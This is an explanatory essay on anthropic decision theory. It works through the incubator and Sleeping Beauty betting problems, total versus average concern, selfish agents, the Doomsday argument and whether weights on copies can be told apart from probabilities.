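An agent with total concern adds up everyone's welfare, so each buyer has a weight of 1. An agent with average concern divides the sum by the number of people, so each of the two buyers on tails has a weight of ½.

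| | *W*ₜ | *W*ₕ | Break-even price with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total concern** | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Average concern** | ½ + ½ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

An agent can pay up to 2/3 while believing the coin is fair. For example, a trustee might have to decide, without seeing how a coin landed, whether to buy each child in their care a ticket that pays £1 on tails. There is one child if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. The trustee can think heads and tails equally likely and still pay 60p a ticket, because the purchase loses 60p on heads and gains 80p on tails.

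The weights need not be equal. In *Against Self-Location* (2024), five copies of a person bet on the numbers assigned to them. They should all bet on 1 if they want the largest total winnings, but on 10 if they care more about heavier copies and the copy numbered 10 is heavy enough. In the incubator, an agent that gave one of the two tails buyers double weight would have *W*ₜ = 3 and would pay up to 3/4.

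Weights can also be negative. Armstrong's earlier post *Anthropic Decision Theory VI* describes Sleeping Anti-Beauty, whose two copies on tails hate each other, so each counts the other's gain as an equal loss. The weights of 1 and −1 cancel, which makes *W*ₜ 0, so neither copy will pay anything for the ticket and both bet as if certain that the coin had landed heads.

### Causes, people and copies

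Armstrong distinguishes several kinds of agent that the formula treats alike. A non-indexical agent is devoted to a cause, such as making paperclips or increasing shareholder value, and wants money only to spend on it. Two winning tickets bring the cause twice as much money as one, so this agent pays up to 2/3. An altruistic total utilitarian also pays up to 2/3, but does so because each winner enjoys the money.

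A copy-altruistic agent cares equally about all its copies but can be selfish towards everyone else. For example, a copy-altruistic Sleeping Beauty would rather eat a chocolate bar than let Cinderella have it, but does not mind which of her copies eats it. She pays up to 2/3 if she adds up her copies' welfare, and up to 1/2 if she averages it and regards her two wakings as separate people. If her copies are selfish towards one another, the most they will pay depends on how they value worlds in which they do not exist.

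A UDT agent can apply the formula directly, but Armstrong derives the same prices from principles that do not mention UDT, beginning with the original Sleeping Beauty problem. Under the principle of anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its future copy will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, a non-indexical Beauty calculates that buying at *x* will bring her cause

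½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

on average, which is positive below 2/3. She therefore commits her later selves to buying below that price. She might make a public promise, put money in escrow, or simply decide to be a consistent person. Her Monday self could not bind her Tuesday self in the same way, because the drug would erase the commitment.

The incubator case has no earlier person to make a commitment, so Armstrong adds the principle of irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, identical agents who face identical choices, with the same probabilities and the same consequences for their utilities, should decide in the same way however the situation arose. The incubator case then has the same answer as a version in which the machine copies a person who already exists. To support the principle, he imagines that Beauty takes another drug that makes her forget everything before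 Monday except her knowledge, preferences and way of deciding. She would have no reason to buy back her memories if someone offered them while she was considering the ticket.

That seems right for the agents discussed here. It would not hold for an agent whose weights depend on people's histories, since she might then learn from her memories whom to favour. But the principle does not cover that case, because the consequences would differ in utility.

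Neither principle determines whether to add or average. An agent that averages over its copies makes the same kind of calculation on Sunday, gets ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, and commits to paying no more than 1/2.

Whether an agent adds or averages matters for a well-known Dutch book argument for thirder odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a Sleeping Beauty who always treats heads and tails as equally likely accepts an even £15 bet on tails on Sunday, and an even £10 bet on heads each time she wakes. On heads she loses £15 and wins £10, and on tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she ends up £5 poorer either way. Armstrong objects that such arguments assume something about how much the copies value one another. The loss on tails depends on adding the two £10 losses. An agent that averages over its wakings counts them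 as a single £10 loss and comes out £5 ahead on tails.

Adding is the natural rule if Beauty keeps the same bank account throughout, but even then she might care about something other than her expected winnings. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) has her maximise the growth rate of her wealth (the Kelly criterion). Her strategy is then the same on Sunday as when she wakes, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her. If tickets cost 50p, for example, her best policy is to spend a third of her wealth on them each time she wakes. This multiplies her wealth by 2/3 on heads, and by 4/3 twice on tails, or 16/9. She stops buying when the price reaches two-thirds of a pound, as she would with total concern.

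### Adding bystanders to the average

An agent with average concern might average over more people than the ticket-buyers. Suppose that it includes Ω bystanders, who buy no tickets and exist however the coin lands. The population is 2 + Ω on tails and 1 + Ω on heads, so *W*ₜ = 2/(2 + Ω) and *W*ₕ = 1/(1 + Ω). With a fair coin, the break-even price is

*x* = (2 + 2Ω) / (4 + 3Ω).

| Bystanders (Ω) | Break-even price |
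|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/7, or about 0.571 |
| 10 | 11/17, or about 0.647 |
| No limit | approaches 2/3 |

If there are no bystanders, a second buyer doubles the population, so an averaging agent gives the first buyer half as much weight. In a population of a thousand, one more person barely changes the divisor, so two gains count for almost twice as much as one.

*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* uses an estimate that about 100 billion humans have ever lived. An agent that averaged over all of them would pay within about two trillionths of a pound of the price that total concern recommends. Average concern therefore produces halfer odds only if the agent cares about its copies and almost nobody else.

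Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove more generally that as the population unaffected by a choice grows, average utilitarianism comes to rank the options as critical-level utilitarianism does. That theory subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's welfare and adds up the results. Here the critical level is the average welfare of the unaffected population, because an additional person raises the average only if they are better off than that. Buying the ticket does not change how many people exist, so the critical level does not affect the choice, and the agent adds the buyers' gains as a total utilitarian would.

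Bystanders cause the same problem for the self-sampling assumption, which applies to a reference class, the set of people who count as relevantly similar. Suppose this class includes the Ω bystanders. A random member then has a 1/(1 + Ω) chance of being in one of the incubator's rooms on heads, and a 2/(2 + Ω) chance on tails. By Bayes' theorem, someone who wakes up in such a room should assign tails a probability of (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω). This equals the price above, since both calculations divide by the number of people in the group.

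Critics of the self-sampling assumption object that its probabilities depend on a reference class whose boundaries look arbitrary. Armstrong considers this closely analogous to a problem with average utilitarianism, whose recommendations depend on which population the agent cares about. It is easier to accept that people differ in whom they care about than that they can choose the probability that a coin lands tails, though the comparison does not make the boundary less arbitrary.

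### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment as an objection to the self-indication assumption. In it, physicists think it equally likely that the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. Before they can do an experiment, a philosopher tells them that the larger number is almost certainly correct, because the larger universe contains so many more people he might have been. He would bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence.

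Armstrong points out that the argument works only if the larger universe contains more philosophers, not just more observers. If each universe contained one presumptuous philosopher, he would be a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times more likely to exist in the larger one but less likely by the same factor to be its philosopher, and the two effects would cancel. So suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains 10²⁴, who all make the same bet.

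If the philosopher has total concern, the weights are 10²⁴ for the larger universe and 1 for the smaller. A ticket that pays £1 if the universe is the larger one is worth almost £1 to him. He can still agree with the physicists that the two universes are equally likely, because he values the ticket so highly for the sake of the 10²⁴ people who would share in a win. If he averages over the philosophers instead, the total weight is 1 in each universe and he pays up to £0.50 for the ticket. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher would also bet at even odds.

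Averaging over all observers also gives a price of 1/2 here, despite the huge number of bystanders. Philosophers make up one trillionth of the population in both universes, so their total weight is the same in each. In the incubator case, bystanders raised the ticket's price only because their number did not depend on the coin.

If some of the philosophers are altruistic and others selfish, an altruist should count only the bets of fellow altruists. Selfish philosophers would choose differently even if everyone believed their decisions were linked, so the two groups' decisions are not linked.

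Armstrong argues that the altruist's bet is no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility when the utilities are large and the probabilities are small. This explains the bet but does not make it much easier to accept. Suppose the physicists' experiment favours the smaller universe by a billion to one. The altruist no longer disputes their probabilities, but he still bets on the larger universe at odds of a million billion to one, almost as though the experiment did not matter.

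### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument uses the self-sampling assumption to conclude that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) puts the birth rank of people alive today (their place in the order of all human births) at about 50 billion. That is typical if humanity ends soon, but remarkably early if many trillions of people are still to come. The argument also depends on the reference class, and the same person can apply it both to *Homo sapiens* and to the whole genus *Homo*.

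To turn this into a decision, Armstrong supposes that an event X, with probability *p*, would ensure humanity's survival. If X happens, *N* people will live in total; otherwise, a smaller number, *n*, will. A second event, Y, also has probability *p* but has nothing to do with survival. An average utilitarian must choose between a ticket that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens.

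The ticket on X pays only when the population is *N*, so its expected value is *p*/*N*. The ticket on Y might pay with either population, so it is worth

*p* × [*p*/*N* + (1 − *p*)/*n*].

This is always greater, because *n* is smaller than *N*. If *p* is ½ and *N* is a thousand times *n*, the ticket on Y is worth about 500 times as much. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between them.

The agent gives X and Y the same probability, but prefers to be paid when there are fewer people because a pound then raises the average more. Someone who saw only its choice might conclude that it was almost sure of extinction. Armstrong attributes this apparent fear of doom to a quirk of the agent's preferences. In *Anthropic Decision Theory VI* he had held that the Doomsday argument was "not present in ADT", since he could reproduce it only with odd agents who were selfish about their own generation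 but cared about the survival of the species, whereas the later version requires only that the agent be an average utilitarian.

Even an average utilitarian can avoid this behaviour by including enough other creatures in the average. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* conservatively estimates that 6.6 × 10¹⁸ mammals have lived in the past 66 million years. If *n* is 200 billion and *N* is a thousand times that, then with those mammals included, the value of the ticket on Y exceeds that of the ticket on X by less than 0.01%.

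*Anthropic Decision Theory VI* applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve, who have a 50% chance of conceiving and, if they do, will have trillions of trillions of descendants. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should be almost certain that they will not conceive, since they would otherwise be improbably early humans. Suppose one ticket pays them £1 each if they have no descendants, and another pays them £1 each if they do. If they are average utilitarians, they value the first ticket about 5 × 10²³ times as highly as the second, even though they think conception has a 50% chance.

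### Problems with averaging

These translations replace strange beliefs with average utilitarian values, which have well-known problems of their own. Gustafsson and Spears (2023) review several in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*. One problem is the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding ten people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. Another is the Egyptology objection, that whether it is good to create someone today can depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were.

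Gustafsson and Spears add an example that resembles the incubator, because one person exists only if chance turns out a certain way. The two states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 | 4 |
| **Option B** | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 | 3 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob gets either 1 or 7 under option A and either 9 or 1 under option B, so B is better for him. But an agent that maximises the expected average chooses A. In the state where Ann exists, Bob has a weight of ½, so his gain of 8 from option B counts as 4. In the other state he has a weight of 1, so his loss of 6 counts as 6. An agent that averages over copies can go wrong in the same way, because the existence of a second copy can lead it to choose the worse option for the only copy that its choice affects.

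Averaging also gives enormous weight to people in small worlds. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, an average utilitarian called Ava gives a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the view that she is the only person who exists. If solipsism is false, she thinks, there are 10¹⁸ individuals. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. Helping the others would raise the average by only 10⁻¹². Helping herself would raise it by one unit if solipsism were true, an expected gain of 10⁻⁹, so she should help herself.

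Teruji Thomas has suggested a different average, which divides the expected total welfare by the expected population. This avoids Ava's problem, but the agent no longer bets at halfer odds in the incubator case. The expected population is 1½ whether or not people buy the ticket, so the agent divides the total utilitarian's calculation by a constant and, like the total utilitarian, pays up to 2/3 for the ticket.

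Thomas's rule can also favour an option that has a lower average however chance turns out. Suppose the first option gives one person at 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nine people at 20 if it lands tails. The second gives nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second option has the higher average either way, but the rule gives the first option 190/10 = 19 and the second 120/10 = 12.

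Restricting the average to a smaller group excludes some seemingly irrelevant lives, but not all of them. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears consider a proposal to average welfare within each generation and then add up the averages. Under this proposal, the ancient Egyptians no longer affect the value of a life that begins today, but other lives that seem equally irrelevant still do. Similarly, for an agent that averages only over its copies, the value of creating another copy depends on how well off the existing copies are, even if they live in another galaxy.

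### Problems with adding

Total concern avoids these problems because each person's contribution is independent of everyone else's. But it lets populous worlds dominate the agent's choices, as they did for the altruistic philosopher. Tarsney and Thomas illustrate this with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. An agent could raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers to create the new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, while an average utilitarian always prefers to raise the existing people to 2.

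The expected total can also be infinite even if every possible population is finite. Suppose the incubator tosses its coin until it lands heads, and creates 2ᵏ people if that happens on toss *k*. This has probability 1/2ᵏ, so each possible value of *k* adds 1 to the expected number of people, and *k* has no limit. The self-indication assumption also fails in such cases. Armstrong notes that ADT still works if the agent's utilities are bounded. But an agent with bounded utility cannot keep adding the same amount for every extra person, so it no longer has total concern.

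The philosopher Thomas Hurka has described a compromise that multiplies average welfare by a function *f*(*n*) of the population *n*, which rises ever more slowly towards a limit. If the agent counts only the ticket-buyers, *W*ₜ is *f*(2) and *W*ₕ is *f*(1). With *f*(*n*) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ, for example, these are ¾ and ½, and the price is 0.6. If the Presumptuous Philosopher applied the same function to his fellow philosophers, he would bet on the larger universe at no more than two to one.

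However, this compromise still gives each person in a large population very little weight, because *f* levels off as the population grows. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* considers an agent whose *f* levels off at about a billion times its value for one person. If this agent gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, and thinks that at least 10²² individuals exist if solipsism is false, it should count its own interests at least 10,000 times as heavily as anyone else's.

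## How a selfish agent values worlds in which it does not exist

A selfish buyer in the incubator cares only about the payoff from their own ticket. On tails, buying gains them 1 − *x*, whatever happens to the other buyer. Heads is harder to value because the machine then makes only one person, who could be somebody else. Armstrong and two writers on the forum LessWrong reached different prices for the selfish buyer because they treated this possibility differently.

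### The likeness to average concern

In the 2011 first version of his paper, Armstrong argued for a price of 1/2. He could not derive it from consistency over time, as he did for agents that care about all their copies, because that principle covers only copies with the same preferences, and selfish copies want different things. The Monday and Tuesday selves in the original Sleeping Beauty problem also want different things if Beauty is a hedonist who barely cares about tomorrow.

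Armstrong argued by analogy. Suppose everyone buys at price *x*. An agent who cares about the average outcome loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails, since the average of two gains of 1 − *x* is 1 − *x*. A selfish buyer has the same loss and gain, and refusing is worth 0 to both. The coin, the number of people and the options are also the same, so he concluded that the selfish buyer should act like the averaging one and pay up to 1/2.

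This analogy compares only the people who exist, so it leaves out how a selfish agent values a heads world in which the machine makes someone else.

### Gnomes in the cells

The forum writer Beluga (2014), in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, argued that selfish agents should pay up to 2/3. Nobody exists beforehand to commit to a price, so Beluga looked for a stand-in. One candidate is a benevolent creator, which is a part of the machine that shares the goals of the people it makes and can program a maximum price into them. It would choose 2/3 for total concern and 1/2 for average concern, the same prices as UDT. But it cannot share the goals of selfish people, because those goals conflict.

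Beluga's other stand-in is a gnome. Each of two cells contains a gnome before the coin lands. On heads, the machine puts one person in cell 1 and leaves cell 2 empty, and on tails it puts one person in each cell. As soon as a gnome sees a person in its cell, it adopts that person's goals.

A gnome doesn't know which cell it is in, so it faces four equally likely cases:

| | Gnome in cell 1 | Gnome in cell 2 |
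|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | A person appears | Nobody appears |
| **Tails** | A person appears | A person appears |

A person appears in three of the four cases, and two of those three are tails. A gnome that sees a person should therefore give tails a probability of 2/3. If the person is selfish, buying is worth 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* = 2/3 − *x*, and the gnome advises paying up to 2/3.

The gnome existed all along and might have seen an empty cell, so this is ordinary Bayesian updating. Beluga sees no reason for a selfish person to reject the advice. But the argument works only if the empty cell also has a gnome. If the machine made gnomes only where it made people, every gnome would be certain to see a person, and its situation would be no easier to analyse than the person's.

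Beluga also explains where the analogy with caring about average welfare fails. Before the coin lands, a gnome can care about the average welfare of whoever will exist, but it cannot care about "the person in my cell" in the same way, because there is a one in four chance that no such person will exist. The nearest equivalent would be caring about the average welfare of the three people who might appear in its cell. Two of them are tails people, so that average also gives a price of 2/3.

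But the gnomes give strange advice to people who are not selfish. Once a gnome has seen a person, it values buying at 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × (1 − *x*) for average concern, which gives a price of 2/3. For total concern there are two gains on tails, so the value is

1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) = 4/3 − 5*x*/3,

which gives a price of 4/5. UDT's prices are 1/2 and 2/3. Beluga thought the gnomes were wrong in these cases and right in the selfish one, but a person deciding whether to trust a gnome needs to know what makes the difference.

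### Caring only about worlds that contain you

The commenter lackofcheese, in *All of lackofcheese's Comments + Replies*, found the difference in what a gnome wants when its cell stays empty. Two operators make the point precise. For any utility function *F*,

I*F*(*w*) = *F*(*w*) if you exist in world *w*, and 0 if you do not;

J*F*(*w*) = 0 if you exist in world *w*, and *F*(*w*) if you do not.

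The operator I keeps the part of a utility function that concerns worlds containing you, and J keeps the rest, so I*F* + J*F* = *F*. If *T* represents total concern, I*T* counts everyone's money, but only in worlds where you exist. A selfish function *S* is already 0 in worlds without you, so I*S* = *S*.

To calculate prices, let B be the cell that would be yours and C the other one. Let *b* and *c* be the money that people in those cells gain, *n* the number of people, and *o* a marker that is 1 if cell B contains a person and 0 otherwise. The single person on heads is equally likely to be in either cell, so there are three worlds: heads with someone in B (probability ¼), heads with someone in C (¼), and tails (½).

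| Utility function | As a sum over cells | Expected value if everyone buys at *x* | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish, *S*** | *b* | ½ − ¾*x* | 2/3 |
| **Total, *T*** | *b* + *c* | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 2/3 |
| **Average, *A*** | (*b* + *c*)/*n* | ½ − *x* | 1/2 |
| **Total where you exist, I*T*** | *o*(*b* + *c*) | 1 − 5*x*/4 | 4/5 |
| **Average where you exist, I*A*** | *o*(*b* + *c*)/*n* | ½ − ¾*x* | 2/3 |

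For I*T*, the heads world with someone in B contributes ¼ × (−*x*), the heads world with someone in C contributes nothing, and tails contributes ½ × 2(1 − *x*). The sum is 1 − 5*x*/4, which is zero at a price of 4/5. For I*A*, tails contributes only ½ × (1 − *x*), so the sum is ½ − ¾*x* and the price is 2/3. In both cases the agent ignores half of the losses on heads, so it will pay more than its counterpart with *T* or *A*.

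Beluga's gnomes have no goals unless a person appears, so when they advise people with total concern, their own utility function is I*T*, and a price of 4/5 is right for them. The people they advise have the utility function *T* and should ignore that advice. A gnome that always adopted the goals its person would have had, even in an empty cell, would also have *T* and would recommend 2/3. Both kinds of gnome give a selfish person the same advice because I*S* equals *S*.

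A gnome with total concern can still find the higher price tempting. Suppose tickets cost 75p and the gnome has just seen a person. Tails now has a probability of 2/3 and would bring two gains of 25p, while heads has 1/3 and would bring one loss of 75p. Buying is worth 2/3 × 50p − 1/3 × 75p, or about 8p. But before the coin landed, the same policy was worth ½ × 50p − ½ × 75p, or −12.5p.

The calculations disagree because the later one omits the world in which the coin lands heads and this gnome's cell is empty. In that world, the person in the other cell hears the same advice and loses 75p. The gnome in the empty cell would like to prevent the purchase but cannot, because its neighbour can't know that the other cell is empty. According to lackofcheese, an agent should therefore count every world that its linked decisions affect, including worlds its observations have excluded. An agent that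 ignores excluded worlds allows others who reason the same way to ignore them too, which it would not want.

Of the five functions, only *T* and *A* stay the same when B and C change places, so only they can serve as the single utility function that UDT requires for both people. The other three differ between the two people, but both still arrive at the same price because the situation is symmetrical.

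The selfish function in the table also has a weakness, because it counts whoever is in cell B as you. A selfish person might object that whoever would have been in that cell, had the coin landed the other way, is a stranger. To settle who would have been "you" on heads, we need a way of identifying people across worlds, and everyday selfishness does not provide one.

### Physical and psychological selfishness

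In the 2017 version of his paper, Armstrong accepts both prices and assigns them to different agents. Even a selfish agent must value some future version of itself, or it would have no reason to decide anything, but there is more than one way to define which versions count. Armstrong takes two definitions from the bodily and psychological theories of identity. To make them easier to tell apart, he names the otherwise identical copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White.

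A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty values only Sleeping Beauty. She distinguishes a world in which she exists alone from a world in which only an identical copy exists, and she is indifferent to what happens in the second. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also values only herself on tails, where both copies exist. On heads, she values whichever copy the machine makes, since that person has her psychology and nobody else does. If everyone buys at *x*, the results for Sleeping Beauty are:

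| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists** | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* |
| **Heads, only Snow White exists** | ¼ | 0 | −*x* |
| **Tails, both exist** | ½ | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

For the physically selfish agent, buying is worth

¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*,

so she pays up to 2/3. For the psychologically selfish agent it is worth

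¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

so she pays up to 1/2, although she might regret that price after learning her name. Snow White's table is the same with the names exchanged. The two definitions differ in a single cell of the table.

The gap between the prices widens with the number of copies. Suppose the machine makes *N* people on tails, and its one person on heads is equally likely to be any of them. A given copy then exists in only one heads world in *N*. A physically selfish copy pays *N*/(*N* + 1), while a psychologically selfish copy still pays 1/2. Armstrong's selfish Presumptuous Philosopher bets at even odds, so he must be psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher with 10²⁴ counterparts in the larger universe would bet on that universe at odds of 10²⁴ to one.

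Beluga recognised this consequence and did not think it a strong objection. The consequence is harder to accept here than for the altruist, who bets so heavily because 10²⁴ people will share in a win. The physically selfish philosopher would benefit only himself, and he takes the bet because, if the universe is small, the person who loses the money is almost certainly someone else.

Psychological selfishness is also awkward, because Sleeping Beauty gives Snow White's money full weight in a world where Snow White is alone and no weight in a world where they both exist, even though Snow White is the same in both. The closest-continuer theory of identity produces similar jumps. lackofcheese agreed that "selfish" does not specify a utility function until someone labels the people in every possible world as "me" or "not me", but wanted an argument for why a human being, and not just an artificial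 example of an agent, would choose these labels. lackofcheese thought that valuing one's closest continuer had at least some intuitive appeal.

Leaving out the 0 in the physically selfish column does not change the price. One might object to including it because anyone who does the calculation must exist. Armstrong compares the calculation to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their position in society, and doubts that the veil can extend to not knowing whether one exists. If Sleeping Beauty excludes the world that contains only Snow White, the other two worlds have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and buying is worth 1/3 × (−*x*) + 2/3 × (1 − *x*). This is again zero at *x* = 2/3, because the excluded world contributed nothing.

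### Selfishness as a mixture of love and hate

Armstrong also describes psychological selfishness as an even mixture of total concern and the attitude of Sleeping Anti-Beauty, whose two copies hate each other. On tails, the other copy's gain counts positively under total concern and negatively for Anti-Beauty, so it cancels out. Under total concern, buying is worth 1 − 3*x*/2. Anti-Beauty loses *x* on heads and breaks even on tails, so buying is worth −*x*/2 to her. The average is 1/2 − *x*, which gives a price of 1/2.

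The mixture also gives a price of 2/3 if both attitudes apply only in worlds where the agent exists. Total concern then becomes I*T*, with a value of 1 − 5*x*/4. The hater loses *x* in only one of the two heads worlds, for a value of −*x*/4. The average of the two is ½ − ¾*x*, the physically selfish value. Describing selfishness as a mixture therefore does not determine which price is right, because one must still decide whether love and hate apply in worlds where the agent does not exist.

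Agents can mix these attitudes with ordinary selfishness, and the most they will pay then depends on the fact that the physically selfish value, ½ − ¾*x*, is half the total value. An agent that gives equal weight to average and total concern values buying at 3/2 − 5*x*/2 and pays up to 3/5. If it combines average concern with physical selfishness in the same way, the value is 1 − 7*x*/4, and it pays up to 4/7, or about 57p.

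### Irrelevant inside details

The table's prices for selfish agents hold only if those agents may evaluate a policy that all the copies follow. Armstrong's other two principles don't cover selfish copies, so he adds a third, called "irrelevant inside details". Suppose two problems have the same setup and the same possible linked decisions, and under each linked decision, each agent gets the same utility in both problems. If all the agents know this, the principle implies that they should make the same decisions in both.

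A psychologically selfish agent has the same utility as an agent with average concern in every world, −*x* on heads, whoever exists, and 1 − *x* on tails. Armstrong derived a price of 1/2 for average concern, so by the principle the price for psychological selfishness is also 1/2. Physical selfishness has half the expected utility of total concern. Doubling all of an agent's utilities does not change what it chooses, so by the same principle the price for physical selfishness is 2/3, as it is for total concern.

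The second match is looser than the first. Half of the total utilitarian's utility is −*x*/2 in each heads world, while the physically selfish agent's utility is −*x* in one and 0 in the other. These values agree only on average. The principle applies exactly only if we treat heads as a single world in which Sleeping Beauty has an even chance of existing.

A causal decision theorist can reject the principle because it covers only linked decisions. If the link failed and, on tails, one copy bought while the other refused, the selfish buyer would still gain 1 − *x*, but the average gain would be only (1 − *x*)/2. Someone who treats the other copy's choice as fixed has to consider such outcomes, so for them selfishness and average concern present different problems. Because the principle leaves these outcomes out, it appears to assume evidential decision theory.

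Armstrong replies that any agent, including a causal decision theorist, would want others and its own future copies to follow the principle. Only selfish agents need the principle, so they can think of it as a deal that benefits them all. This gives them a reason to make the deal in advance, if they can. It does not give a causal decision theorist a reason to think the deal binds people who never had the chance to make it, as in the incubator case.

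Without the principle, a selfish causal decision theorist needs a probability for tails, and pays up to 1/2 as a halfer or 2/3 as a thirder. Beluga thinks the most sensible way to turn the question of how probable tails is into a decision is to ask what odds a selfish agent should accept. But if selfishness has two meanings, asking this does not give a single answer.

### A number for not existing

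The physically selfish agent assigns 0 to worlds in which it does not exist, but it could use any other constant, *K*. In the incubator, such a world has a probability of ¼ whether or not people buy tickets. Buying is then worth ¼*K* + ½ − ¾*x* and refusing is worth ¼*K*. The constant cancels, so the break-even price is still 2/3. The psychologically selfish agent does not need a constant here, because the machine always creates somebody it values.

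The constant matters when a policy affects whether the agent exists, as lackofcheese warned. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives an example called Procreation. A man who follows functional decision theory is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might never have been born. He places a high value on existing, even miserably, so the theory recommends having children.

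Schwarz gives no numbers, so suppose the man's life is worth 10 to him without children and 4 with them, and leave the children's welfare aside. There is an 80% chance that his father's decision was linked to his own. Otherwise, his father would have had him anyway. A policy of having children guarantees that the man exists, and is worth 4. A policy of not having them is worth

0.8 × *K* + 0.2 × 10 = 2 + 0.8*K*.

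| Value of not existing (*K*) | Having children | Not having children | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4 | −2 | Have children |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Have children |
| 2.5 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | Do not have them |

Nothing about the father, the children or the man's own life changes between the rows. The zero point of his welfare also matters. Adding 10 to the value of both lives would not affect what he would pay for any ticket, but if *K* stayed at 5, having children would be worth 14 and not having them 8, which would reverse his decision. Expected utility theory normally lets us add the same amount to every outcome, but here we would have to add it to *K* too.

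Schwarz presents the case as an objection to functional decision theory, because its followers have much worse lives than causal decision theorists. A causal decision theorist who already exists compares 10 with 4 and has no children, whatever the value of *K*. With the numbers above, followers of functional decision theory have worse lives, but more of them exist. Whether that is a better result depends on *K* as well as on how good the lives are. Even so, the man cannot lose his existence by remaining childless. If he is selfish and takes account of the fact that he exists, he has little reason to give up 6 units of welfare to secure his existence.

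Some philosophers deny that any value of *K* could describe what is good for a person. In *The Value of Existence*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) examine John Broome's argument for this kind of view. If it were better for someone to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Parfit shared this worry and held that causing someone to exist could benefit that person without being better for them than the alternative.

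Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that "better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs. States of affairs are abstract, so they can be compared even if they never come about, but the person has to exist for the relation to hold. If she does exist, her life can be better for her than never existing, and non-existence is then worse for her. It does not follow that non-existence would have been worse for her if she had never existed, because the relation would not have held without her. They can say this without assigning a level of welfare, even zero, to people who never exist.

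On this account, *K* represents how a living person ranks a world without them. That suits the man in Schwarz's example, who is alive and wants to know what his existence is worth to him. It is less clear how to apply the account to the incubator from UDT's ex ante standpoint, where no person exists yet to do the ranking. An agent can still have preferences about worlds in which it does not exist. In Nolan's example, a person wants their parents to be happy even if that person had never been born. But this preference concerns the parents' welfare, so it belongs to the *J* part of the person's utility function and varies from world to world, whereas the *J* part of a purely selfish function must be constant.

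## Whether a weight on copies is a value or a probability

The prices so far came from agents who agree that the coin is fair but give the ticket-buyers different weights. A sceptic could reply that the weights are just probabilities, and that an agent who pays 2/3 thinks tails is more likely than heads. We cannot refute this by observing the agent's bets.

### What a bet reveals

In the formula for the break-even price, the probability of tails appears only in the product *p*ₜ*W*ₜ, and the probability of heads only in *p*ₕ*W*ₕ. Very different agents can therefore pay the same price:

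| Agent | *p*ₜ | *p*ₕ | *W*ₜ | *W*ₕ | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinks the coin fair, adds up the buyers** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Thinks tails twice as likely, averages the buyers** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Thinks tails four times as likely, halves the average on tails** | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |

The same holds for any decision. Pick a positive number *c*(*w*) for each world. Then

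Σ P(*w*) × *u*(*w*) = Σ [P(*w*) × *c*(*w*)] × [*u*(*w*) / *c*(*w*)].

The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum fixes that without changing which policy is best. Doubling the odds of a world therefore has the same effect as doubling the weight of everyone in it.

Ordinary decision theory avoids this problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same wherever the agent wins it. If a pound is worth as much to someone on heads as on tails, the price they will pay for a £1 bet on heads shows how likely they think heads is. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, notes that there would be no way to define probability if the value of every reward depended on how it came about. When the agent has copies, people disagree about this assumption, because "a pound for each buyer" goes to two people on tails and one on heads.

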